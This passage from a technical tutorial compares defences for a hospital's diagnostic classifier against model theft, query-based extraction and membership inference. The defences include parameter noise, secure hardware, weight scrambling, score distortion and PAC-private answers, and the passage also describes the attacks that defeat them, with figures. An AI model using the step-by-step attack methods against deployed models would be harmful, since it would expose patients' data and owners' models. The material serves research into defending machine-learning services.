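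A sounder repair is for the hospital to draw one set of fixed noise, store the noisy weights, delete the clean ones, and add fresh noise around the stored weights for each query. Averaging then recovers only the stored weights, and the membership guarantee holds for any number of accounts under the post-processing rule. The fresh noise still makes the stored model slower to copy, but each clinic's answers contain error from both the fixed and the fresh noise.

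## Scrambled parameters that only an authorised server can restore

A thief who takes a parameter file containing fixed noise gets the same working classifier that clinics use. To prevent this, the hospital can store scrambled parameters that produce wrong answers on their own, and keep the information needed to correct them somewhere safer. An authorised server then corrects the computation for every query, so clinics get the clean model's answers. By contrast, the hospital never removes fixed noise, so the error stays in every answer.

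Ordinary encryption makes a stolen file useless, but the server has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, and an intruder who controls the machine can then read them from memory. Defences against such an intruder usually rely on secure hardware, such as Intel's SGX or Arm's TrustZone, a part of the processor that hides its memory even from the machine's own operating system.

### Running the whole model in secure hardware

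*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) uses secure hardware to let customers run a private model on their own machines. A clinic could then use a hospital's classifier without sending its patients' records anywhere.

1. The clinic's secure hardware starts the hospital's program, creates a pair of encryption keys and signs a report showing which program is running.
2. The hospital checks the report and sends the weights, encrypted so that only that program can read them.
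3. The program encrypts the weights again with a key tied to the processor, and the clinic stores them on an ordinary disk.
4. For each query, the program decrypts the weights inside the secure hardware, returns the answer and adds one to a counter. It stops answering once the clinic has used the queries it paid for.

Hanzlik and colleagues prove that the clinic learns no more about the weights than it could by querying the hospital's own server. If the encryption is sound, the clinic cannot tell the encrypted weights from an encrypted zero, so it learns nothing useful from the file. The proof assumes that the hardware works as intended, and they warn that an attack had already broken the generation of SGX they used. The clinic might also reset the counter by restoring an old copy of the program's saved state, unless further hardware prevents it.

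MLCapsule took 1.145 seconds to classify an image with VGG-16, a large image network, and the same code took 0.736 seconds outside the secure hardware. But neither version used a graphics processor (GPU), which runs such networks much faster. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) reports 7.7 images a second for ResNet18 inside SGX and 289 on an unprotected GPU.

The hospital's logistic regression has only 21 parameters and would fit in secure hardware. But owners of large networks want to run most of the computation on a GPU, whose memory the thief can read, so they need weights that the GPU can compute with but that are useless to the thief.

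### Scrambling a few hundred weights

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *NNSplitter*, make a network useless by changing a tiny fraction of its weights. Their method works on a finished network:

1. It picks a value $c$ near the middle of the network's weights and allows changes only to weights very close to $c$. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, $c$ was −0.0012 and the eligible weights lay within 0.00008 of it.
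2. A second program, the controller, picks filters in each layer. A filter is a group of weights that together produce one of the layer's outputs.
3. An optimiser changes eligible weights in those filters to make the network's errors as large as possible, with a penalty for each weight it changes. The new values stay within the network's normal range, so they do not stand out.
4. The controller gets a higher reward the further accuracy falls, and the process repeats until accuracy stops falling.

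The scrambled weights go into ordinary memory. The secure hardware stores the positions of the changed weights and a single number $c$, which can approximate all the original values because they were nearly equal. For ResNet-18, the secret is 275 positions and one value.

| Network and dataset | Weights changed | Clean accuracy | Scrambled | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 275 of 11.17 million | 93.07% | 10.00% | 93.07% |
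| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 876 of 28.15 million | 92.39% | 10.78% | 92.39% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 782 of 9.80 million | 70.50% | 1.34% | 70.50% |

The scrambled networks are about as accurate as random guessing. The effect depends heavily on which weights are changed. Changing 275 randomly chosen weights in ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy only to 91.35%.

The secure hardware can correct the answers without giving the GPU the true weights. Suppose the hospital's three clean weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, the constant is −0.5, and the stored file has −2 in place of the 2. For a patient with measurements (0.2, 0, 0.1), the file gives log-odds of −0.85. The secure hardware has a record that the first weight is 4 too low, so it adds 4 × 0.2 and gets the correct −0.05. In a large network, it makes this correction in each layer, but only for the few outputs that the changed weights affect.

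### Rebuilding the model from the scrambled file

A thief with some training data can try to repair the network by retraining it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues retrained the scrambled VGG-11 with 10% of the original data and reached only 48.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Retraining has recovered more accuracy under other protection schemes. *Deep-Lock* (2020) describes an attack on an earlier scheme in which 10% of the data restored accuracy to 78.53%. In *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (2021), retraining with a wrong key reached 46.73% with 1,000 images and 86.31% with 10,000, a fifth of the training set.

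Public pretrained models give the thief a much better starting point. Owners often fine-tune a network that others trained on public data, using their own data. This usually changes each weight only slightly, so the public version contains a good estimate of every weight the owner has hidden.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used this in an attack called Collapse, described in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*. To undo changes like NNSplitter's, the attack compares the stolen weights with the public ones, replaces those that differ by a suspicious amount with their public values, and retrains on at most 1% of the task's data. Keeping the changed weights within the normal range does not hide them from this comparison.

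In tests on an image network adapted to CIFAR-100, an attacker who used the scrambled weights unchanged reached an accuracy of 1.94%, while Collapse reached 90.28%, almost the same as the 90.44% from unprotected weights. Retraining the public model on the same data without the stolen file gave only 68.44%, so the file added almost 22 percentage points. A hospital that trained its network from scratch would avoid this attack, but it would need enough records to train without the public model.

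### Hiding every weight cheaply

Later schemes alter all the weights in a layer. If $W$ is the layer's matrix of weights, the schemes that Zhou, Li and colleagues studied all store some version of

$$\tilde W = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi .$$

Here $S$ changes a few entries (as NNSplitter does), $L$ adds a mask built from a few secret directions, $D$ rescales each column, and $\Pi$ shuffles the columns. The secure hardware can undo all four with little computation.

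Adding independent random noise to every entry of $W$ would hide the weights far better. But to correct the output for an input $X$, the secure hardware would have to multiply $X$ by the whole noise matrix. That takes as much work as multiplying $X$ by $W$, so using the GPU would save the secure hardware nothing.

Rescaling and shuffling leave each column pointing in its original direction. Suppose a public column is (3, 4), the private version is (3.1, 3.9), and the owner doubles the private column and moves it to another position. The thief finds (6.2, 7.8) and can match it to (3, 4) because the two point in almost the same direction. An attack called ArrowMatch identifies shuffled columns this way, then estimates their lengths by retraining.

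ArrowCloak, a 2025 scheme, was designed to counter ArrowMatch by adding a different multiple of one secret vector $v$ to each column. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that breaks it without queries or training data. Because every column contains some of $v$, its direction dominates the variation between columns, and a standard matrix decomposition finds it. The attack removes that direction from both the stolen and the public columns, matches what remains, and works out how much of $v$ to subtract from each stolen column. It took 11.5 seconds on BERT-base, a language network with about 110 million parameters. The three rebuilt classifiers gave the same answers as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs.

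ArrowCloak's designers did not prove their claim that breaking it is as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much modern cryptography. They only rewrote their scheme to look like that problem, when they needed to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors.

Using more secret directions weakens the attack but increases the secure hardware's workload. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues measured this trade-off on BERT-base, which labelled sentences as positive or negative.

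| Secret directions | Agreement of the rebuilt model | Work in secure hardware, compared with running all protected layers there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

The attack fails completely only when the scheme saves no arithmetic. Redrawing the mask regularly does not solve the problem, because Collapse separates the weights from the masks by comparing four versions of the same layer. Each redraw gives the attacker more to compare, much as fresh noise does for an extractor.

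### Splitting the network

Other designs keep part of the network in secure hardware and run the rest on the GPU. Zhang, Gong and colleagues attacked five of these designs by filling the hidden part with public weights and retraining on the service's answers to a few queries. The table gives their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100.

| Design | What it protects | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Membership inference accuracy |
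|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Nothing | 81.6% | 82.8% |
| DarkneTZ | Last layer | 70.1% | 81.1% |
| Serdab | First four layers | 78.0% | 82.9% |
| Magnitude | Largest 1% of weights | 74.8% | 67.6% |
| SOTER | A random 20% of layers, with the rest rescaled | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| ShadowNet | Non-linear steps, with the other layers scrambled | 78.5% | 83.7% |
| Everything in secure hardware | Whole network | 15.4% | 50.0% |

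The membership results matter most to patients. Training on private records changes weights throughout a network, so hiding some weights leaves traces of the records in the rest. This objection also applies to NNSplitter, which left more than 99.9% of the weights unaltered in every network tested. The 50% in the last row means this attack did no better than guessing, but it had only labels and a limited number of queries. A stronger attack using the model's answers might succeed.

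Zhang, Gong and colleagues therefore split the network before training. Their design, TEESlice, leaves a public network unchanged and trains small added pieces on the private data. The GPU receives only the public weights. The private pieces stay in secure hardware, which encrypts the intermediate results it sends out. Against TEESlice, the stolen copy reached 10.9% accuracy and membership inference reached 50% accuracy.

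Protection lowered ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.9% to 76.8%, although the average drop across datasets was much smaller. The protected network processed 47 images a second, about six times as many as when the whole network ran in secure hardware but only a sixth as many as without protection.

### Newer ways to scramble

*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scrambles the whole network with random matrices and runs all of it on the GPU. Multiplying a layer's inputs by a secret matrix and its weights by the inverse leaves their product unchanged, so the GPU can compute with scrambled versions of both. Non-linear steps do not preserve such products, so they need a separate method. The secure hardware handles only the input and the final answer, which reduces its exchanges with the GPU to two per query. Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model, and the paper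 gives a proof that the scrambled network reveals nothing about the original weights. Zhou, Li and colleagues did not test Collapse on Amulet.

They instead proposed their own successor to the schemes they broke, which mixes columns together and rows together, so that a stolen column no longer matches any single column in the public model. Collapse reached an average accuracy of 62.2% against this design, no better than retraining the public model without the stolen file. But they did not adapt the attack to the new defence, and they do not claim that it is secure in general. The design is also slow. In their prototype, one of BERT-base's 12 blocks took 903 milliseconds, and the GPU's calculations took only about five of those. Most of the rest was spent moving data and correcting results.

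A hospital that rents a cloud server may not need to scramble its parameters. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues note that recent NVIDIA server GPUs have their own secure hardware, which could protect a large network without scrambling. Phones and older machines generally lack such hardware.

### Protecting the secret

Every scheme fails if the thief gets the secret as well as the file. *LoREnc* (2026), which locks large models and stores the restoration keys in secure hardware, explicitly excludes leaked keys and physical attacks from its analysis. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) likewise assumes that the channel storing the key is secure. Attackers may be able to learn something from the secure hardware without opening it. The survey by Zhao and colleagues describes model theft using electromagnetic emissions and the timing of memory caches.

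A leaked secret also does more damage than a stolen file with fixed noise, because the secret restores the clean model, which has no privacy guarantee.

### Queries to the restored model

Scrambling does not affect what a paying customer can learn, because the server undoes it before answering. A rival can still copy the hospital's logistic regression with 21 queries, and gets the clean weights instead of noisy ones. An insurer can run membership inference on the clean model's answers. Amulet aims only to prevent an attacker from learning more than these answers reveal. Hanzlik and colleagues add separate defences inside the secure hardware, including one that checks for suspicious sequences of queries.

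| Attack | Fixed noise, clean weights erased | Scrambled weights, secret safe |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the file | Thief gets the served model | File is useless unless the thief can rebuild the model |
| Extraction by queries | Rival copies the noisy model | Rival copies the clean model |
| Membership inference from answers | Limited if the noise gives differential privacy | As effective as against the clean model |
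| Membership inference from the stolen file | The same limit applies | Depends on what the scrambled weights still reveal |

The hospital can combine the two defences by adding fixed noise to its logistic regression, erasing the clean weights, and keeping the noisy ones in secure hardware. A thief would then have to break the hardware to get even the noisy model, and the patients' privacy guarantee would still hold after the theft. If the hospital used NNSplitter to scramble the noisy weights of a larger model, the post-processing rule would no longer cover the stolen file, because NNSplitter uses training data to decide which weights to change. The hospital could avoid this by running the method on public data.

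## Noise on the answers compared with noise on the parameters

A hospital that keeps its classifier's parameters on its own server could add noise to the answers instead. It then adds noise to far fewer numbers. Zhu and colleagues point out that an image classifier may have millions of parameters but return scores for only 1,000 classes. The hospital's classifier returns two scores. Answers also change less than parameters when the training data change. Two networks trained on different halves of the patients can have very different parameters and still give almost every patient the same diagnosis.

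Adding noise to the answers has two drawbacks. Anyone who steals the clean parameters gets an unprotected model. Each answer computed from clean parameters can also reveal a little more about the patients, so a privacy guarantee covers only a limited number of queries.

For logistic regression, answer noise is no smaller than parameter noise. Fixed noise of 0.078 per weight shifts the log-odds of a record of length 1 by about 0.078, however many weights there are. Adding noise of that size directly to the log-odds would give clinics equally large errors, but the privacy losses would grow with every query, as they do with fresh parameter noise. Answer noise is therefore mainly of interest for deep networks, where nobody can calculate how much parameter noise a finished model needs.

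### Changing the scores but not the label

*MemGuard* presents a defence against attackers who train a classifier to recognise members from their scores. The owner trains a similar classifier and alters the scores to confuse it. For each query, the service

1. uses the owner's classifier to estimate the probability that the record is a member,
2. looks for the smallest change to the scores that moves this estimate to 50% without changing the predicted label,
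3. applies the change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a set limit.

Suppose the hospital's model returns 0.99 and 0.01, and the owner's classifier estimates the probability of membership at 80%. If changing the scores to 0.80 and 0.20 would lower the estimate to 50%, the total change is 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38. With a distortion limit of 0.19, the service makes the change half the time, and the average estimate falls to 65%.

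On a dataset of places people had visited, MemGuard reduced the accuracy of every attack tested to that of random guessing, with an average distortion of about 0.8 in the model's scores. Without the defence, the strongest attack was right 81% of the time. The predicted labels never changed, so the model's accuracy stayed the same. Two of the attacks were adapted to MemGuard, one by training on altered scores and the other by rounding them.

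However, labels alone can reveal membership. An overfitted model makes few mistakes on its training records and many on new ones, so an attacker can guess "member" whenever the predicted label is correct. On a balanced test, the accuracy of this attack is

$$\frac12 + \frac{\text{accuracy on members} - \text{accuracy on non-members}}{2} .$$

The models used to test MemGuard were heavily overfitted, and the formula gives the following results for them.

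| Training data | Model's accuracy on members | Model's accuracy on new records | Accuracy of guessing from correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places visited | 100% | 60.3% | 69.8% |
| Texas hospital stays | 99.98% | 51.6% | 74.2% |
| Images of colorectal tissue | 99.0% | 72.0% | 63.5% |

MemGuard does not affect the last column, because it never changes a label. On the hospital and tissue data, this simple guess would have done at least as well as every score-based attack in the original test, even without the defence.

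### Attacks that use only labels

More elaborate label-only attacks can also separate members from non-members when the model labels both correctly. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, measure how far a record is from the decision boundary. For logistic regression this distance is

$$\frac{|\ln\frac{p}{1-p}|}{\|w\|} ,$$

so it contains the same information as the score $p$. With clean weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, a patient with a score of 0.83 is 0.69 from the boundary. An attacker can find this distance by changing the measurements until the label flips, even if the service hides or distorts the score.

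Deep networks behave similarly. Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, found that members tend to be further from the decision boundary than non-members. For their most overfitted model on CIFAR-10, the average change needed to flip the label was 1.08 for members and 0.11 for non-members. The attack's AUC with 131 queries per record was 0.82 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100, and levelled off after about 2,500 queries. Limiting queries would therefore do little to protect models as overfitted as these.

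Li and Zhang also describe an attack that never sends the target record to the service. The attacker queries the service with other records, trains a local copy on those records and the service's answers, and checks the copy's loss on the target. Records that the original model had memorised tended to have a lower loss on the copy too. An owner who watches for repeated queries about one patient would miss this attack.

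The attacks by Choquette-Choo and colleagues were almost as accurate against MemGuard as against an undefended model. Of the defences they tested, only differentially private training and strong regularisation meaningfully reduced leakage, including leakage about unusual records. The hospital already needs strong regularisation to keep its parameter noise small. If its noisy weights are differentially private, the resulting limit on membership inference also applies to label-only attacks, because the labels depend only on those weights.

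These results come mainly from small training sets and are reported as average accuracy. *OSLO* (2024) notes that earlier label-only attacks typically needed many queries and identified few members at low false positive rates. It proposes an attack that needs only one query.

### More noise for confident answers

*Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* introduces DynaNoise, which adds more noise when the model is more confident. It works on the logits, the numbers that the network converts into scores at the last step. For scores $p_1, \dots, p_k$, it calculates

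$$R = 1 + \frac{\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}{\ln k}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \sigma_0^2(1+\lambda R),$$

where $R$ is 0 when all classes have equal scores and approaches 1 when one class has almost the whole score. For the hospital, a score of 0.83 gives $R = 0.34$ and a score of 0.99 gives $R = 0.92$. The service adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to each logit, divides the results by a constant $T$ greater than 1, called the temperature, and converts them into scores.

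| Data | Accuracy, clean and defended | Confidence attack, clean and defended | LiRA, clean and defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8%, 78.1% | 61.2%, 50.1% | 61.0%, 53.4% |
| ImageNet-10 | 79.6%, 79.6% | 58.2%, 53.2% | 57.2%, 56.0% |
| Film reviews | 86.4%, 86.1% | 51.6%, 50.0% | 53.6%, 50.2% |

The confidence attack guesses "member" whenever the highest score is above 0.9. Dividing the logits by the temperature can defeat this attack without hiding any information. For example, a temperature of 3 lowers a score of 0.99 to 0.82, but an attacker who knows the temperature can multiply the log-odds by 3 to recover the 0.99, apart from the noise. In the paper's tests, raising the temperature weakened the attacks more than raising either noise setting did. An attacker who corrects for the temperature might therefore undo much of the measured protection.

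The version of LiRA in these tests was also weak. It used only three shadow models, pooled their losses instead of fitting a separate distribution for each record, and did not apply the defense to the shadow models. DynaNoise has no formal guarantee and explicitly excludes label-only attacks. Its noise can change a label, but accuracy falls only slightly, which suggests that this seldom happens. A label-only attack should therefore still be able to measure a record's distance to the decision boundary.

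### Laplace noise on safety classifiers

A safety classifier screens chatbot conversations for harmful content or signs of distress. Its training data may include what real people wrote about self-harm, so membership can be very sensitive. In *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026) attacked such classifiers by targeting the conversations that were hardest for a separately trained classifier to label. If the target model was still confident about one of these, it had probably memorised it. On a classifier that detects users in need of emotional support, the attack identified 19% of the training conversations labelled as distress at a false positive rate of 5%, about 3.5 times as many as existing attacks alone.

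As a defence, Hughes and colleagues added Laplace noise to the logits. At noise scales up to 0.1, the attack's AUC fell by 2 to 5 percentage points and the classifier's accuracy fell by less than 1 point. For one small model, a scale of 0.5 lowered the AUC from 0.87 to 0.70.

The protection at 0.1 is slight. With two classes, noise of that scale typically shifts the log-odds by 0.2, so a score of 0.83 becomes about 0.80 or 0.86. Taking 5 points off an AUC of 0.87 still leaves a strong attack. The test did not include an attacker who repeats queries and averages the answers. It also used a set of trial noise levels instead of noise scaled to a sensitivity, so the results have no epsilon.

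### Answers with a proved limit

Differential privacy offers one way to prove a limit on what noisy answers reveal. The owner splits the patients into separate groups, trains a model on each, and returns the result of a noisy vote. One patient can change only one vote, so the owner can calculate how much noise is needed. But each query uses part of the privacy budget. When Zhu and colleagues fixed the overall cap on attack accuracy at 73.1%, equivalent to an epsilon of 1, the voting method's accuracy fell to that of random guessing as the number of queries grew.

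Zhu and colleagues' own method, PAC-private prediction, applies the PAC privacy noise theorem to the answers. It works as follows.

1. The owner prepares 128 subsets of the records, with each record in half of them, and trains a model on each subset.
2. The owner draws one subset in secret and uses its model for every query.
3. For each query, the service runs all 128 models and measures how much their labels vary.
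4. It adds noise to the secret model's label, scaled so that the answer reveals at most a small amount of information $b$ about which subset was drawn, and returns the most likely class after the noise.
5. It calculates what an ideal attacker would now believe about the secret subset, and uses those probabilities to set the noise for the next query.

The owner must use the same subset for every query. If the service drew a new one each time, almost every record would soon have been used at least once, and an attacker could guess "member" for everybody.

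The last step is necessary because customers can choose queries based on earlier answers. Suppose an attacker has narrowed the secret down to two subsets and finds a query on which the model for one of them disagrees with the other 127 models. The service would add relatively little noise if it used the variance across all 128 models, because their labels hardly vary. The variance across the two remaining candidates is about 32 times as large, so the service increases the noise variance by the same factor.

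This recalibration makes the information leakage add up in a simple way. By the chain rule for mutual information, the total leakage is the sum of what each answer adds to the earlier ones. If $L_t$ is the amount that answer $t$ adds, the recalibration keeps every $L_t$ at or below $b$, so after $T$ queries

$$L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_T \le bT .$$

For small budgets, the limit on attack accuracy is then approximately $\frac12+\sqrt{bT/2}$. With $b = 2^{-32}$ and a million queries, it is 51.08%.

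| Data | Accuracy, trained on all records | Accuracy, trained on half without noise | Accuracy, private answers at $b = 2^{-32}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 87.4% | 87.2% | 85.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.4% | 95.8% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.0% | 77.8% | 56.1% |
| Film reviews | 87.1% | 85.1% | 69.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the exact accuracy was 87.79%, while the best published differentially private training without public data reached 72.32% at an epsilon of 1. The two figures are not entirely comparable, because differentially private training produces weights that the owner can publish.

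Zhu and colleagues also attacked their own service, using the best possible rule for inferring membership from the answers. With a budget of $b = 2^{-32}$, the attack was right about half the time after a million queries. With a budget about a million times larger, $b = 2^{-12}$, the service's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose only to 88.35%, but the attack identified every member correctly after 600,000 queries.

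### Which answers become random

The accuracy barely changes between $b = 2^{-16}$ and $b = 2^{-32}$, even though the noise on disputed answers becomes hundreds of times larger. Under the noise formula, the service adds no noise if all 128 models give the same label, because that label reveals nothing about the secret subset. If even one model disagrees, the noise at $b = 2^{-32}$ has a standard deviation of thousands, compared with a difference of 1 between the labels. With two classes, the answer is then practically a coin toss. Making the noise larger changes little once it is large enough to randomise these answers.

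The average accuracy therefore hides a serious problem for borderline patients. A clinic might receive a random diagnosis with no sign that anything was wrong. It could check by sending the record five times. If two labels were equally likely, all five answers would match with a probability of 1 in 16, so a changing answer would usually reveal the disagreement. At this budget, the extra queries would add little to the leakage.

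The method also works only for labels. Scores vary between models even when the labels agree, so they need much more noise. When Zhu and colleagues added noise to the scores instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 33.4% at $b = 2^{-32}$.

The guarantee assumes that attackers learn about the secret subset only from the answers. An attacker who stole the server's files could get all 128 models and find out which one was in use. As with fresh noise, all customers' queries count towards the same budget.

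As with PAC-private weights, the guarantee does not hide who was in the cancer hospital's pool. An insurer who sends an applicant's record several times and gets different labels learns that the 128 models don't all give it the same label, possibly because 64 of them were trained on it.

### A student that the owner can publish

To avoid running out of budget, Zhu and colleagues used private answers to train a new model, called a student. They sent the service 210,000 public images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, all from the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The images did not need labels because the service supplied them.

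The service correctly labeled only 58.7% of these images, which differ from those in CIFAR-10. A filter then discarded the images whose labels could have come from noise. It kept about 84,000, and more than 95% of their labels were correct. A student trained on them reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, better than the private service.

The student depends on the private records only through the 210,000 answers. By the post-processing property, the same 50.49% limit on membership inference therefore applies to the student, however many queries it answers and even if the owner publishes its weights. A student trained on 5,000 answers reached only 64% accuracy, so the method needs a large supply of suitable public data. Zhu and colleagues tested the method only on CIFAR-10 because they knew of no similar public collections for their other datasets.

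The hospital would need many records from people outside its pool. Zhu and colleagues suggest that customers' queries could serve as the public data, but a clinic's queries are patient records too. The privacy guarantee covers only the original pool, so a published student model could expose the clinic's patients.

This noise also does little against extraction, because a rival could train a copy in much the same way as the student, by sending the same public images and collecting the labels. The rival would not have the owner's filter, but could repeat each query a few times and discard images whose labels changed. Zhu and colleagues give a limit of under 1% for model extraction after a million queries at $b = 2^{-32}$, but it concerns an attacker who tries to reproduce exactly the model trained on the secret subset. A rival does not need that model to make good predictions.

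### Noise near the decision boundary

A defence against extraction can instead randomise the answers that help an extractor most. In 2019 Zheng and colleagues proposed the boundary differentially private layer. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* describes it as making the answers for all records near the decision boundary hard to tell apart. In the settings that *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* reports, the service flipped the label 48% of the time for records within 0.125 of the boundary and left all other labels unchanged. The epsilon of 0.01 limits what an answer reveals about which side of the boundary a record is on, but it does not limit membership inference.

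The flips harm people with borderline cases. Suppose a tenth of a clinic's patients are inside the zone, and the clean model diagnoses 60% of them correctly. With the flips, that falls to 50.4%. Overall accuracy drops by only about one percentage point, but one patient in ten gets a nearly random diagnosis. Answering "uncertain" would probably serve the clinic better, though it would reveal to an extractor where the zone is.

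Yan and colleagues call the layer's protection very significant, but note that in its designers' own experiments extraction could come close to 90% with many queries. They later broke the layer with a query-flooding attack, which averages repeated answers. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* gives the layer as an example of a defence where the usefulness of the service and of the attacker's copy lie along a 45-degree line, so making the copy worse makes the service worse for users by about as much.

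For a linear classifier, an attacker does not need to average out the flips, because the random answers show where the zone is. If the attacker sends ten nearly identical records from inside the zone, the labels will be mixed about 99.8% of the time. Outside it, all ten will match. By repeating this test while halving an interval 20 times, the attacker can locate a point on the zone's edge in about 200 queries. If each record has 20 measurements, 20 points on one edge and one on the other are enough to work out the boundary, which runs midway between the two edges. This takes about 4,200 queries, which cost $2.10 at Google's 2016 price.

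*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) avoids this weakness in a related setting, where a service uses predicted costs to recommend the cheapest option. Near a boundary between options, the service picks one of the neighbouring options at random. It stores the choice for that group of options and reuses it whenever the same group comes up, so repeating or slightly changing a query does not produce a new draw. A classifier that did the same would in effect have a slightly shifted boundary, as with fixed parameter noise, and a rival could copy that boundary instead.

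Other defences distort only the answers to queries that seem suspicious, or craft changes to the scores that mislead a model trained on them. According to Zhao and colleagues, crafted changes can protect strongly against extraction but may need more computation and careful tuning to keep the service useful. Misleading scores give little protection against an attacker who trains on labels alone.

### A choice for the hospital

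If the five hospitals with 25,000 pooled records expect 10,000 queries a day from all their clinics, the best choice depends more on the type of model than on whether they host or publish it.

| | Logistic regression | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted only | Fixed noise, clean weights erased | PAC-private labels, or a model trained with DP-SGD |
| Published parameters only | Fixed noise | A student trained on private labels, or a model trained with DP-SGD |
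| Hosted and published | The same noisy weights for both | The same published model for both |

With logistic regression, fixed noise is the best choice in every case. At $\lambda = 0.01$, it limits attack accuracy to 52.1% for any number of queries and barely changes the scores. The hospitals should first check that such strong regularisation leaves the model accurate enough. If it does not, answer noise will not help, because weaker regularisation also lets one patient change the answers more.

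A hosted deep network could use PAC-private labels. At $b = 2^{-32}$, a year of queries would raise the limit on attack accuracy to about 52.1%, similar to the limit for logistic regression. But the labels would not hide who was in the pool, so the hospitals would do better to fit only the last layer of a public network, as described earlier, and add fixed noise to it. A lender that draws its pool from a credit register covering nearly every adult would take less risk with PAC-private labels, because being in the register reveals very little.

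If the hospitals published a model's noisy weights and sold more accurate answers from the clean ones, those answers would need less noise than the published weights contain, and the first day's 10,000 queries would leave no useful limit on membership inference.
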